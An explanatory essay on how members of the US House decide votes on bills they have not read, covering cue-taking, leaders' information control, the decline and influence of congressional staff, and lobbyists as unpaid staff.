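Burke was due to testify again on 17 March 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026). The Next Web reports that he testified that month that the office had grown to 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of them with less than a decade of service, and that he expected AI to add to their work. He said the number of attorneys had grown by 59 per cent and their average experience had fallen by 22 per cent, but he measured from a different starting point than the table above, so these percentages don't continue its figures.

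The office has also started to let clients skip its legal review. On a new "formatting only" track, which Burke described in 2025 as the first of its kind, clients who already have text can ask the office just to format it. Burke reasons that not every client wants a full review, and that the lawyers can then concentrate on those who do. This is sensible, since members introduce thousands of bills that have little chance of passing. But a bill that has only been formatted will presumably look much like one that a drafter has questioned line by line, and its sponsor may later try to attach it to a must-pass package. Unless somebody asks for a legal review then, members could vote on text that no legislative lawyer has checked, whether a lobbyist, a staff member or an AI system wrote it.

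## How members decide how to vote without reading the bill

Most members read shorter documents and ask people they trust, and never speak to the lawyers who drafted the bill. On 2 July 2025, the day before the House passed the final version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reporter asked Joe Wilson, a South Carolina Republican, whether he had read all of it. He replied that "what we have to do is trust the leadership" and that he had read "all the different summaries", according to Raw Story's *'I read summaries'* (2025). He said he had faith in Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, and in the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and answered "No, not them" when the reporter asked whether a politician might lie to him.

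### What a member has in hand

A party's whips, the members who count its votes in advance, send notices with the schedule, the leadership's recommendation and talking points. The committee that handled the bill supplies a summary and sometimes a section-by-section analysis by its staff. Interest groups write to say what they want. The member's own staff condense all this into a memo, often with the official cost estimate. Colleagues offer advice up to the moment of the vote.

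For *Information Control* (2011), the political scientist James Curry interviewed 30 people, mostly current and former House members and their staff, about how they learn what is in a bill. One member described the whips' material as "mostly vote recommendations and talking points; less substance". Leaders can explain a bill much more fully when they need to. During the debate over the health care bill of 2009 and 2010, they spent days in total going through it section by section in party meetings, where members could ask questions throughout.

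Committee members have more access to the text, but sometimes only briefly. Several people told Curry that committees let members' staff read a draft in the committee's office on the day before the markup. The staff could take notes but could not take the draft away, and each copy was labeled with the name of the office it was for, so that the committee would know who had taken one. Another staff member recalled getting a bill 15 hours before a markup, although the committee's rules required 48. By then his office's amendment no longer fitted the text, and the deadline for amendments had passed.

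He had also noticed that committee papers were clear about the provisions the majority was proud of and less clear about anything that might put a member off.

### Taking cues

The classic accounts of voting in Congress start from this shortage of time. *The Legislator as Specialist* notes that Donald Matthews interviewed senators and found that they recognise specialists among their colleagues and defer to them. Matthews later worked with James Stimson on a general theory of how House members vote, published in 1975. In their theory, a member who has to vote on an unfamiliar subject looks for a cue in the position of a colleague who knows more about it, and with whom he would probably agree if he had time to study it himself.

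John Kingdon, who also studied how members decide to vote, found that they rely heavily on one another. According to Curry, Kingdon found that they mostly ask colleagues at least as senior as themselves. Both studies suggest that most members expect at first to vote with their party, and change their minds only if they learn something about the bill that makes this hard. So a leader who wants a bill to pass doesn't have to persuade most of the party that every clause is good, and it may be enough that nobody hears anything bad about it.

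### When to believe someone who knows more

Taking a cue is sensible only if the person giving it is worth believing. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when this is true, for legislators in *Who Controls?* (1994) and for citizens more generally in their book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). In the model, as Lupia (2004) describes it, a listener has to choose between two options. A speaker tells her that one is "better" or "worse", and he can lie. She is unsure how much he knows and what he wants.

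Unless something else keeps a speaker honest, he can persuade a member only if she believes both that he knows the answer and that he wants what she wants. The chance that someone will check his claim, a possible penalty for lying, or the visible effort of making the claim can make up for a lack of trust in him.

A penalty for lying can give a member reason to believe a whip she doesn't think well of, as long as she has a rough idea of what he would gain by lying, what he would lose if caught, and how likely he is to be caught. Suppose that her vote is worth 10 units to him and that being caught in a lie would lose him 30 in later cooperation. If the chance of being caught is one in four, lying loses him 7.5 on average, so he does better to lie. If the chance is one in two, it loses him 15 and he does better to tell the truth. A speaker's visible effort is weaker evidence. It shows her that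 the matter is important to him, but he may still want the opposite of what she wants.

A clause in the 2025 bill barred states from regulating artificial intelligence, and Brendan Boyle mentioned it to the House in the middle of the night. If Marjorie Taylor Greene had been listening, she could have assumed that he knew something about the bill, because he was the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee. But he wanted the bill to fail and she wanted it to pass, so she would have had little reason to rely on his opinion of it. The effort he made to raise the clause would not have helped her much either, since he was up all night arguing against the bill anyway and mentioned the clause only as one of many.

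Boyle's claim was easy to check, though. The clause was about 450 words long and takes two minutes to read, and he would have looked foolish if he had made it up. Greene could therefore have believed him about what the bill contained while ignoring his advice on how to vote.

Her own leaders met the first two conditions for the bill as a whole, since they knew a lot about it and, like her, wanted it to pass. On the AI clause, however, her interests differed from those of whoever had put it in. Nobody had to lie to her about the clause, because not mentioning it was enough. The outside forces don't protect against this, because a penalty for lying doesn't apply to omissions, and Greene couldn't check a statement that nobody had made to her. She could have asked whether anything in the bill took powers away from the states, and then a colleague would have had to tell her or lie.

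### Legislating in the dark

Curry thinks that leaders often keep members uninformed on purpose. His first example is the economic stimulus of 2009. At around 10:30 p.m. on 12 February, negotiators for the two chambers filed the final text, which ran to 1,100 pages and 175,000 words. It had grown by more than 60,000 words since the House first passed it about two weeks earlier. Debate began 13 hours after the filing, and the House had passed the bill by 3 p.m. the next day, with only seven Democrats opposed. "Not one member has read this," said John Boehner, the Republican minority leader.

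Curry agrees that nobody could have read the whole bill in the time available, because at 200 words a minute it takes about 14 and a half hours. That conclusion depends on the assumed reading speed. At the average of 238 words a minute, a member reading without a break could have finished with about 45 minutes to spare, though presumably nobody did.

Curry (2015) developed the argument into a book, *Legislating in the Dark*, using interviews, an analysis of bills and what he observed while working for a House appropriations subcommittee in the summer of 2007. Leaders, by which he means committee chairs as well as party leaders, know far more about most bills than other members do, partly because they have more staff. They can also stop other members from catching up, and he studied three ways they do it.

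One tactic is for leaders to bring a bill to the floor very soon after its text becomes available. Another is to change the bill at the last minute with a self-executing rule. Leaders write the changes into the special rule that sets the terms of debate, and the changes take effect when the House adopts the rule, without a separate vote. Fewer than 6 per cent of special rules contained such changes in 1989 and 1990, but almost a third did in 2007 and 2008. A former leadership aide told Curry that a committee chairman had complained that he would take a ten-page bill to the Rules Committee and it would come out at 30 pages. The third tactic is to make the bill itself long and complicated.

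For the dissertation, Curry measured all three on 275 important bills that the House considered between 2001 and 2008. The House reserves the first few bill numbers in each Congress for the Speaker, so he counted a bill as a priority for the leaders if it was on the same subject as one of those reserved bills.

| Average or share | Leaders' priorities | Other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Layover | 127 hours | 228 hours |
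| Changed by a self-executing rule | 35% | 20% |
| Length | 35,831 words | 23,395 words |
| Policy areas covered | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Some layovers were far shorter than average. In 2008, leaders brought a dense, 100-page renewable energy tax bill to the floor two minutes after it became available.

Curry's firmest finding is on layovers. When Curry allowed for other differences between the bills, a priority bill was still about 69 per cent more likely than another bill to reach the floor at any given moment. The difference in self-executing changes was less certain, and the difference in length disappeared, though bills on the president's priorities were still longer when his party controlled the House. Together, the factors Curry tested explained less than a tenth of the variation in the bills' length or breadth. Hiding things is therefore not the main reason bills are long, though leaders may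 well do it. Missed deadlines and the need to trade across subjects probably matter more.

Leaders also seemed to hurry bills that lobbyists were likely to care about. Bills in the top quarter for lobbying spending on their subject had an average layover of 102 hours, compared with 255 for the rest. Curry argues that with more time, lobbyists would give members a second account of the bill.

Lee Drutman, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, reports that it links all three tactics to more partisan voting in both the majority and the minority, and that complexity had the most consistent effect. Curry argues that members who know little about a bill stay with their party because they have trouble finding reasons to break with it.

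Leaders might also save these tactics for bills that were going to split the parties anyway. The dissertation offers some support for this, since bills changed by self-executing rules tended to pass by narrower margins. Curry's later study with Frances Lee linked somewhat more partisan votes to closed procedures on the floor, but not to writing laws behind closed doors. Short layovers and self-executing rules are floor tactics, so both studies can be right. Still, the book doesn't show that longer layovers would make Congress much less partisan.

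### Dividing the work or controlling it

Relying on specialists also has advantages, because a House of 435 members can't have 435 experts on every bill and would waste effort trying. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue in *An Informational Rationale for Restrictive Amendment Procedures* that specialised committees can be an efficient way for the whole chamber to get information that takes effort to collect. The argument extends to limits on amendments, because a committee has more reason to do the work if it knows that the full chamber won't heavily amend its bill. Members can still check the specialists, since they choose their leaders, vote on the terms of debate and can reject the bill.

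Curry objects that members who lack the information to judge a bill usually can't judge the person describing it either. Leaders are also hard to remove. He cites a count of only 15 serious challenges to party leaders in the House between 1863 and 1977. But in October 2015 a group of conservative Republicans revolted against Boehner, by then Speaker. Their main complaint, similar to one he had made himself in 2009, was that he had shut them out of making laws.

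A staff member or AI system summarizing a bill has to leave things out. A 1,000-word summary of a 200,000-word bill is half of one per cent of its length. The people who know the bill well enough to choose what to include are often the ones who want it to pass. "You can certainly cherry pick what you give to them," one party leadership staffer told Curry. Reading the bill wouldn't solve this, as the food-aid cut of 2025 shows. The same staffer called the demand to read it "almost a little bit disingenuous", and Curry writes in LegBranch's *Is the House of Representatives Legislating In the Dark?* that reading is "far from enough".

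Another leadership staffer told him that members would vote the same way even if they had two more weeks. The staffer has a point about many of them. Don Bacon knew about the contempt clause in 2025 and still voted for the bill. But committees guard their drafts carefully, which would be odd if information made no difference.

Curry also describes a case where access to a draft did make a difference. In the early 1980s John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, tried with President Reagan's support to weaken the Clean Air Act. The bill looked certain to pass. Then the staff of Henry Waxman, a Democrat from smoggy Los Angeles, got hold of the administration's draft recommendations. Waxman and his allies turned the debate to the unpopular provisions and won amendments in committee, and Dingell withdrew the bill.

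### When cues mislead

Twelve of the people Curry interviewed were members who had never held a leadership position, or worked for such members. Eleven of the twelve trusted what their committees told them, but only three trusted what their party leaders told them, and all three were close to the middle of their own party. None of the five moderates trusted what their leaders told them, and one called the leadership's material "useless for somebody from a swing district". The sample is small and came largely through referrals, but members trusted their leaders less when they had less in common with them, as Lupia and McCubbins would lead us to expect.

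The moderates found other people to ask. A former Republican member said that in the Tuesday Group, a club of moderates, someone from the relevant committee might point out details with "implications people haven't caught up with". Greene and Mike Flood needed that kind of warning in May 2025. Members who distrust their leaders have a reason to set up such arrangements, so members who trust their leaders may be more likely to miss something the leaders leave out.

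Trusting a committee is also risky because its staff answer to a chair who usually wants the bill to pass unchanged. A more detailed summary is not necessarily more neutral. When Drutman covered banking as a Senate staffer, he relied on a law firm's summary of a draft of the Dodd-Frank financial reform because it was much more detailed than the committee's. The firm, Davis Polk, represented the banks. Drutman criticises Curry for mostly ignoring information of this kind. A member's staff who have summaries from both sides can at least compare them to look for omissions.

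Curry did not measure how many members would have voted differently if they had known more. This is hard to measure because two members who vote the same way may be following each other or may simply agree. The political scientist Adam Zelizer addressed this problem with an experiment in 2015, when he gave research on bills to randomly chosen legislators in one state. He says in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* that briefing 20 legislators produced about one extra cosponsor. He returned in 2016 with research on veterans' bills, partly to find out whether the effect spread to colleagues.

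As Zelizer says, an effect of one in 20 is modest, and it may be smaller when party leaders press members for their votes. Cosponsoring a bill is also a different decision from voting on one. But the House passed its bill in May 2025 by a single vote, and one in 20 of the 215 members who supported it is about 11.

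## Unelected staff: what they decide, and how their numbers and experience fell

A member of Congress who wants to know what is in a bill usually asks an aide. Each House member may employ up to 18 people full time, but most of them answer constituents, deal with the press or run the office. About a quarter of personal staff have legislative jobs, according to *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025). That leaves four or five people in each office to follow every bill.

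Four people splitting the 200,000 words of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in May 2025 could each have read their share in about three and a half hours, less than half the time available. But none of them would have read the whole bill, so they could easily have missed an effect that depends on two sections, such as the combined effect of the two food-aid cuts.

### What a member can't see

The member is the principal and the aide is her agent. He knows more about the bill than she does, which economists call hidden information. She also can't see how much work went into his advice, which they call hidden action. If he has one night to brief her on 300 pages, he can read them all or just shorten the committee's summary. The two memos may look much the same, and she will probably find out which one she got only if a clause he missed causes trouble later. He might also leave out a clause because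 he approves of it, or because he wrongly assumes that she does. Political scientists call the gap between what a principal would have wanted and what she gets "agency loss".

A member has some protection against this. She can hire an aide who shares her views and dismiss him if he lets her down. The aide usually belongs to her party, and his career tends to rise with hers. Aides in other offices read the same bill, and those who work for her opponents have a reason to point out what he missed.

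These checks are weakest when a legislator opposes a clause that her own party supports, as Marjorie Taylor Greene did with the 2025 bill's ban on state AI laws. An aide who agrees with the party may see no reason to warn her about the clause, and dismissing the aide afterwards doesn't change the vote. Warnings from opponents, like Brendan Boyle's, are easy to discount.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, argue that aides have become less loyal to individual members and more loyal to their party. Many hope to work later for lobbying firms, campaigns or interest groups close to one party, so they have less reason to help a member oppose party leaders. Of 12,938 people who held senior or policy jobs with House members over nearly two decades, fewer than 50 worked for members of both parties.

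### Malbin and his critics

The personal staffs of members of Congress grew fivefold between the end of the Second World War and the 1970s. The political scientist Michael Malbin did fieldwork among congressional staff in the 1970s and published *Unelected Representatives* in 1980. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) summarizes his conclusion that some aides were faithful surrogates for their members, but many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. Voters had not chosen these aides and couldn't remove them. But Malbin accepted that "Congress could not function in today's world without the staff" it had come to depend on.

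Other scholars thought that members had more control than this. John Kingdon argued in 1973 that aides had little influence on votes, except with junior members and those from competitive districts. Aides and members nearly always agreed, but he thought this was because members hired people who already shared their views. Christine DeGregorio argued that members give important work mainly to loyal, long-serving aides. Robert Salisbury and Kenneth Shepsle described each member as the head of a small enterprise. The member hires and pays the staff, but the organisation also shapes the member's behaviour. By 1989 Kingdon had moved closer to Malbin's view, and conceded in a new edition of his book that staff might influence votes more than he had suggested.

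Kingdon's original argument covers aides who want something different from their members, but not an aide who wants the same thing and hasn't read the clause. DeGregorio's argument is more useful in that second case, but it applies only if aides stay long enough to earn a member's trust.

### Measuring an aide's influence

Aides' names don't appear on bills, so it is hard to separate their work from the member's. Kao and Ji did so by tracking aides who moved between offices. They found roughly 2,800 of them in House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 aides and 732 representatives. If one office introduces fewer bills after an aide leaves, and her new office introduces more, the change is evidence of what she contributes.

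By one estimate, aides account for at least 40 per cent of the difference in bills introduced between the more productive half of offices and the less productive half. An aide's effect began when she arrived and lasted until she left. Members accounted for most of the difference between offices on the main left-right scale, though aides pulled the more extreme offices somewhat towards the middle of their party. On a second, less partisan scale, aides accounted for about 80 per cent of the difference.

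This working paper is good evidence that aides influence which bills a member introduces, even though Legislative Counsel write most of the statutory wording. But most of those bills never leave committee, and a member also votes on hundreds of measures that others introduced. Kao and Ji expect personal aides to matter less after a bill is introduced, because committee staff manage the hearings and markups, and members often look to party leaders for guidance on floor votes.

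Montgomery and Nyhan looked at votes directly. They linked two House members if the same senior or policy aide had worked for both within the current Congress or the previous two, and asked whether linked members resembled each other more than their party, district and other characteristics would predict. Their model is:

y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is a member's score, either for voting record or for success in moving bills through Congress, and Wy is the average score of the members linked to her by shared aides. Xβ covers the characteristics that would make members alike anyway, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The key number, ρ (rho), measures the extra resemblance between linked members. If ρ is 0.03 and the average score of a member's linked colleagues rises by one point, her predicted score rises by 0.03 points.

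| Score | Aides who link the offices | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with bills | Senior only | 0.043 | 0.010 to 0.096 |
| Success with bills | Senior and policy | 0.013 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
| Voting record | Senior only | −0.003 | −0.029 to 0.020 |
| Voting record | Senior and policy | 0.028 | 0.013 to 0.047 |

Two of the four estimates are clearly above zero, and both are small. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that chiefs of staff and legislative directors matter more for moving bills, while policy aides matter more for the many votes that senior staff don't follow closely. This is plausible, but they say they had no clear theoretical guidance on which group would have an effect.

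They also checked whether aides move between members who are already alike. Members linked by junior aides, who should have little influence on legislation, did not reliably resemble each other. But for members linked by senior aides who moved between them only later, the estimate for success with bills was 0.027, with an interval wide enough to include the main result. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from aides choosing similar bosses.

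Aides could have a lot of influence even if ρ is small, because ρ measures only what an aide carries from one office to another. Just 12 per cent of senior and policy aides held such jobs with more than one member. ρ would miss the influence of an aide who spends ten years deciding what a single member hears about.

### What aides think voters want

An aide deciding which clauses to mention needs some idea of what people at home would object to. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed the chiefs of staff and legislative directors of House and Senate offices. More than 80 per cent of those who answered said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. The survey also asked them to guess what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion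 made by combining large national surveys with information about who lives in each district or state.

Aides guessed poorly at opinion in their own districts. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across districts, but 91 per cent of aides underestimated it in their own. On carbon dioxide limits, 78 per cent underestimated support. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides seemed to assume that voters agreed with them. On each of the five policies, the guesses of aides who favoured it and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points.

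The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average and for their current member for five, but those who had been there longest guessed no more accurately than the rest. A close election didn't reliably make their guesses more accurate either.

Only 101 aides from 91 offices answered, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. They resembled senior aides in general on most characteristics the researchers could check, although 54 per cent worked for Democrats, compared with 43 per cent in Congress as a whole. The errors are probably too large and consistent for a somewhat unusual sample to explain.

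The same survey gives weaker evidence on whether campaign money changes aides' minds. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Each aide reported only how many items applied, so nobody had to reveal whether the contributor item did. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 per cent of aides would have picked the extra item. But the standard error is 0.27, so the 95 per cent range runs from below zero to about 98 per cent. An aide can also get a new perspective from a donor's lobbyist for reasons unrelated to the donation.

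In the same survey, 55 per cent of Democratic aides, but only 21 per cent of Republican ones, said that information from their party's leaders was extremely or very important to their advice. If an aide takes his account of a bill from the leadership, his memo does not give the member a second opinion on the leadership's talking points.

### How Congress built up its staff

Congress hired experts largely so that it wouldn't have to rely on the executive branch and private groups for expertise. In 1913 its 135 standing committees had about 300 aides, mostly clerks or secretaries, as the tax scholar George Yin recounts in *Legislative Gridlock and Nonpartisan Staff* (2013). The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 let most committees hire up to four professionals on merit and without regard to party. Party still mattered, and about a third of these professionals left when Democrats took control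 in 1949. In 1970 Congress raised the limit to six and let the minority party choose two. By 2010 committees employed about 2,600 people.

The Congressional Research Service was modelled on a bureau that Charles McCarthy set up in Wisconsin in 1901 to digest information for legislators. Around 1900, as a doctoral student working at the university library, McCarthy had seen a state legislator ask for "anything on railroads", receive a large pile of books and leave without opening one. Dozens of states copied his bureau, and Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin wanted the same for Congress. When the Senate couldn't pass a full bill in 1914, he added the money to an appropriations bill, and similar riders funded the service every year until 1946. Today 90 per cent of the service's staff have graduate degrees, according to Cross and Gluck.

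In 1921 Congress created what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and reports on how well programmes work. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term, which partly protects the office from whoever holds power.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to give early warning of the effects of new technology, had much less protection. Its board had six senators, six representatives and a non-voting director. The board approved each study, sometimes softened the wording of conclusions, and could tell the director whom to hire. Individual members placed their own people on the staff. Yin writes that after about six years the office was "highly politicized" and that its staff then tried to become less so. By then it worked on subjects from health care to defence. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

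### How far the numbers fell

In the same period, the new Republican majority cut committee staff. The cuts were especially deep at the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, according to TaxProf Blog's summary of a 2018 article by Yin. These cuts are central to the usual story of decline, which the political scientists Timothy LaPira, Lee Drutman and Kevin Kosar told in the essay collection *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020).

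The apparent size of the decline depends on the starting year and on who is counted. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, shows that the House had 8,831 staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023. The previous edition, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2021* (2021), shows a fall of 14 per cent since 2009, which implies about 10,500 staff in 2009. *Congress has a staffing problem too*, from the think tank Brookings, gives figures for the GAO. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, described the Library's losses in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2026.

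| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House staff, from 1977 | 8,831 | 9,247 (2023) | up 5% |
| House staff, from 2009 | about 10,500 | 9,247 (2023) | down 12% |
| GAO | 4,905 (1975) | 2,989 (2015) | down 39% |
| Library of Congress | over 5,000 (early 1990s) | about 3,100 (2026) | down 38% or more |

The House has slightly more staff than it did in 1977, but they do different work. Petersen found that staff had shifted from committees to members' own offices, and that the offices of party leaders and the House's administrative officers had grown. Committee staff spend years on one subject, so the shift gives members more help with letters, press and constituents, but probably fewer people who can explain a difficult clause. The growth in leadership offices also makes members more dependent on their leaders for information, as James Curry argues in LegBranch's *To Be Effective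 Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*.

The figures for the research agencies also need care. The GAO mostly studies existing programmes, so its losses affect what members know about current law more than about new bills. A table from Brookings (2017) shows that its staff had begun to grow again, from 2,849 to 2,989 over the last three counts, and puts the Congressional Research Service at 609. Newlen gave no separate figure for the research service, which is part of the Library of Congress, as are the librarians and cataloguers. He was also asking for money when he said that the Library's staffing had barely changed since fiscal 2015 and that its budget had stayed level since fiscal 2024 while pay and prices rose.

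### Pay and turnover

Kao and Ji found that the average aide earned just under $45,000 a year, stayed in Congress for just over two years and held each job title for 1.3 years. Their records cover only seven years and miss any service before or after, so the true average stay is probably longer, though still far short of the 12 or 13 years that Congressional Research Service staff typically serve. Senior aides stay longer, as the nine-year average in the 2016 survey shows, but a junior aide may be the one who reads the bill.

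Pay wasn't always a reason to leave. In 1981 Salisbury and Shepsle wrote that it was good and often far higher than aides would earn elsewhere. By 1995 it was lower than in private firms or the executive branch, and it kept falling for years when adjusted for inflation. More recently it has risen, at least for the lowest-paid aides. In 2022 the House set a minimum salary of $45,000, about what the average aide had earned over the previous several years.

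Higher pay for aides can't prevent turnover caused by a member's own departure. Of the 100 members of Congress whose offices had the highest turnover in 2025, 78 were Republicans, according to the data company LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review*. LegiStorm attributes much of that to Republican members who left for executive branch jobs early in the year.

Staff experience seems to help new members and committees most. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) is a working paper on whether experienced aides make members better at passing laws. According to Kao and Ji, the published version found that such aides helped new members and committee chairs, but not the average member. Kao and Ji also cite research that found more legislative output from committees with experienced staff. These results suggest that committees lost more from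 the cuts than an ordinary member's office would have, though they measure how much legislation gets through, not how well anyone understands it.

### What expert staff added to tax bills

The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation show what a stable group of experts can do. Congress created the committee in 1926 after a feud between Senator James Couzens and the Treasury Secretary, Andrew Mellon. It has ten members, rarely holds hearings and exists mainly to employ its staff, who numbered about forty economists, lawyers and accountants when Yin wrote in 2013. They think up options for the House and Senate tax committees, analyse them, help turn the chosen one into a bill and estimate how much the bill would raise.

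The tax staff work for both chambers and both parties, so a member of the minority can question the people who helped develop the bill. Turnover also used to be low. When Republicans took over both chambers in 1953, nobody left the tax staff except to take better-paid work, and from 1926 to 1965 the staff had only three chiefs. Someone who had worked on the last tax bill was usually there to explain how the next one would change it.

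Yin's 2018 article traces a long decline in what he calls structural tax legislation, bills that repair the basic workings of the tax system. After 1990, partisan aides took a larger part in tax bills, and the joint committee's staff spent more time on revenue estimates and less on "helping directly in the formation of legislation", as TaxProf Blog reports. The timing is equally consistent with the idea that losing experts leads to worse tax law and the idea that polarised parties lost interest in technical repairs and therefore in the people who make them.

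Yin was the committee's chief of staff from 2003 to 2005, so he knows the work well and may also think highly of it. But in his 2013 essay he asks whether nonpartisan experts can have real influence and still keep the distance from party politics that makes their expertise valuable. A neutral adviser who does more to shape a bill gives its opponents more reason to stop treating him as neutral.

### Legislatures with hardly any aides

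In many part-time state legislatures, members have few aides or none. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. Elsewhere, several members may share an aide. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, there is no consistent evidence that members who share an aide vote more alike, and some estimates suggest they vote less alike. Montgomery and Nyhan's result for Congress may therefore not hold everywhere. Legislators without aides depend on committee colleagues, the legislature's central staff and lobbyists to explain bills to them. They did not hire these people and cannot dismiss them for leaving something out.

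## Lobbyists as a source of unpaid staff work

Members of Congress also get free help with bills from lobbyists. In a 1960 book, the political scientist Donald Matthews quoted a senator who said that lobbyists could tell him "in thirty minutes or less what it would take me hours to learn". Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that most lobbying is help of this kind. In their account, lobbyists look for members who already share their clients' goals and seldom try to change a member's mind. They give these members' offices research, ideas for amendments, material for speeches and news of what other members are planning.

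### Why lobbyists call on their friends

A 1963 study of American trade policy found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on people who already agreed with them, and later research found the same pattern more widely. Scholars mostly explained lobbying as either trade, in which members exchange votes for campaign contributions, or persuasion, in which lobbyists change members' minds with information. Both explanations suggest that lobbyists should instead concentrate on undecided members.

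The idea that lobbyists buy votes has other problems. Neither side can enforce the bargain, and the sums are oddly small. One careful study of farm bills implied that farm groups won votes in 1985 with extra contributions of only $180. Many think tanks and public interest groups give no money, yet legislators still meet with them and ask them to testify.

Persuasion explains those meetings better. But a member who only has to vote yes or no can already take cues from colleagues, whips and committees, so she seems to have little need for a lobbyist's long report. The report is much more useful to her if she is trying to write an amendment and her aides are busy.

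### An office's budget

In the model, a legislator wants progress on one issue, A, and on all her other issues, O. Her office has a limited amount of effort to divide between them. Her choices must satisfy this constraint:

O + pA ≤ I, where p = 1/(r(1 + m)) and I = E + L/(1 + m)

- O and A are the amounts of progress she makes.
- E is her office's own effort, for example in staff hours.
- r is the progress that one hour of work on A produces. An hour on the other issues always produces one unit.
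- L is help on A that the lobbyist gives whatever the office does.
- m is the help he gives for each hour that the office itself spends on A.
- p is the price of progress on A, measured in progress given up on other issues.
- I is the office's total budget once it has the lobbyist's help.

Hall and Deardorff compare L to a simple grant. A lobbyist makes this kind of grant by handing over material for a speech the member had already decided to give. They compare m to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient contributes too. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the member tells an aide to set aside other work and develop it with the lobbyist.

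Neither kind of help changes what the legislator wants. How she responds to a matching grant depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily she shifts towards an issue when progress on it takes less work. If progress on A takes half as much work, the ratio of A to O is multiplied by 2^σ. It quadruples if σ is 2, and rises by about 40 per cent if σ is 0.5.

Suppose an office has 60 staff hours a week and, without help, would spend 12 of them on issue A. To keep the arithmetic simple, r is 1, so an hour of work on either issue produces one unit of progress.

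| Help from the lobbyist | Office's hours on other issues | Office's hours on A | Lobbyist's hours on A | Total hours on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 hours, whatever the office does | 56 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| One hour for each of the office's, σ = 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One hour for each of the office's, σ = 0.5 | 51 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The simple grant adds only two hours of work on A, because the office moves eight of its own hours to other issues. When σ is 2, matching help adds much more work on A for each hour the lobbyist gives. He gives 20 hours, and the office moves eight of its own from other issues to A. If σ is below 1, matching help lets the office do more on its other issues too.

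Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is usually the more realistic version, because a lobbyist can't offer an amendment himself and has to work through the member's office.

The table also roughly shows who ends up knowing the subject. The simple grant increases the total work on A, but the office's own staff do only four of the 14 hours. If the member later has a question about A, the lobbyist may be the only person who can answer it. With matching help and a high σ, her staff spend more time on A than before and probably learn more about it.

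### Allies, effort and votes

The model implies that lobbyists should help their strongest allies most. The office in the example already spent a fifth of its time on A, so a simple grant of ten hours added two hours of work on A. An office that spent half its time on A would have added five. Lobbyists should give opponents nothing, and have no practical way to take hours away from them. They should also mostly leave undecided members alone, since those members might waste the help or use it against them.

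This help should affect what allies do more than how they vote. An ally would vote the lobbyist's way anyway, but with his help she can offer an amendment, make a speech or negotiate with colleagues. If Hall and Deardorff are right, studies that measure lobbying's influence only by votes will underestimate it.

The evidence that lobbyists concentrate on allies is good, but it isn't an independent test of Hall and Deardorff's model, because they designed the model to explain that pattern. They also cite research by David Whiteman, who found that congressional offices often turn to like-minded lobbyists for help, as we would expect if members see lobbyists as extra staff.

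*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) cites a newspaper report that lobbyists working for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements of more than a dozen members in the 2009 House debate on health care. This example shows lobbyists doing an aide's work, but not that the statements changed the law.

Foster (2021) tested rival theories of lobbying by looking at which firms lobby. Firms with interests in many issues were less likely to lobby and spent less on it, which Foster takes as support for theories in which lobbyists supply information. But lobbyists supply information both when they persuade legislators and when they help them with their work, so this result is consistent with both.

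One objection to the model is that lobbyists do chase undecided members before important votes. Hall and Deardorff accept this, and say it should happen when a member has weak views on the issue, the decision will be a public vote and the result is in doubt. The House vote of May 2025, which leaders won by one vote, met at least the last two conditions. Even then, a lobbyist may give his allies a list of wavering colleagues to persuade. Hall and Deardorff argue that all three conditions seldom hold at once, partly because so much of an omnibus bill is settled in committee or in private.

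### Which offices get the help

Congress has fewer staff in its committees and research agencies than it once had, and lobbyists may have taken over some of the work those staff did. The political scientist Joshua McCrain writes in *Cashing In On Connections* that lobbyists "are filling the void". Political scientists writing for Good Authority also argue that staff cuts leave policymaking to lobbyists and interest groups.

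The model partly supports them. If the office in the example had only 30 hours a week and received the same simple grant of ten hours, it would do best to spend all 30 on other issues and leave issue A entirely to the lobbyist. A smaller staff can therefore make an office more dependent on the same amount of help.

But Hall and Deardorff also predict that lobbyists will prefer the more productive of two equally committed allies. Committee leaders have professional staff and influence over the agenda, so an hour spent helping them accomplishes more. Lobbyists may therefore give the least help to the offices that need it most.

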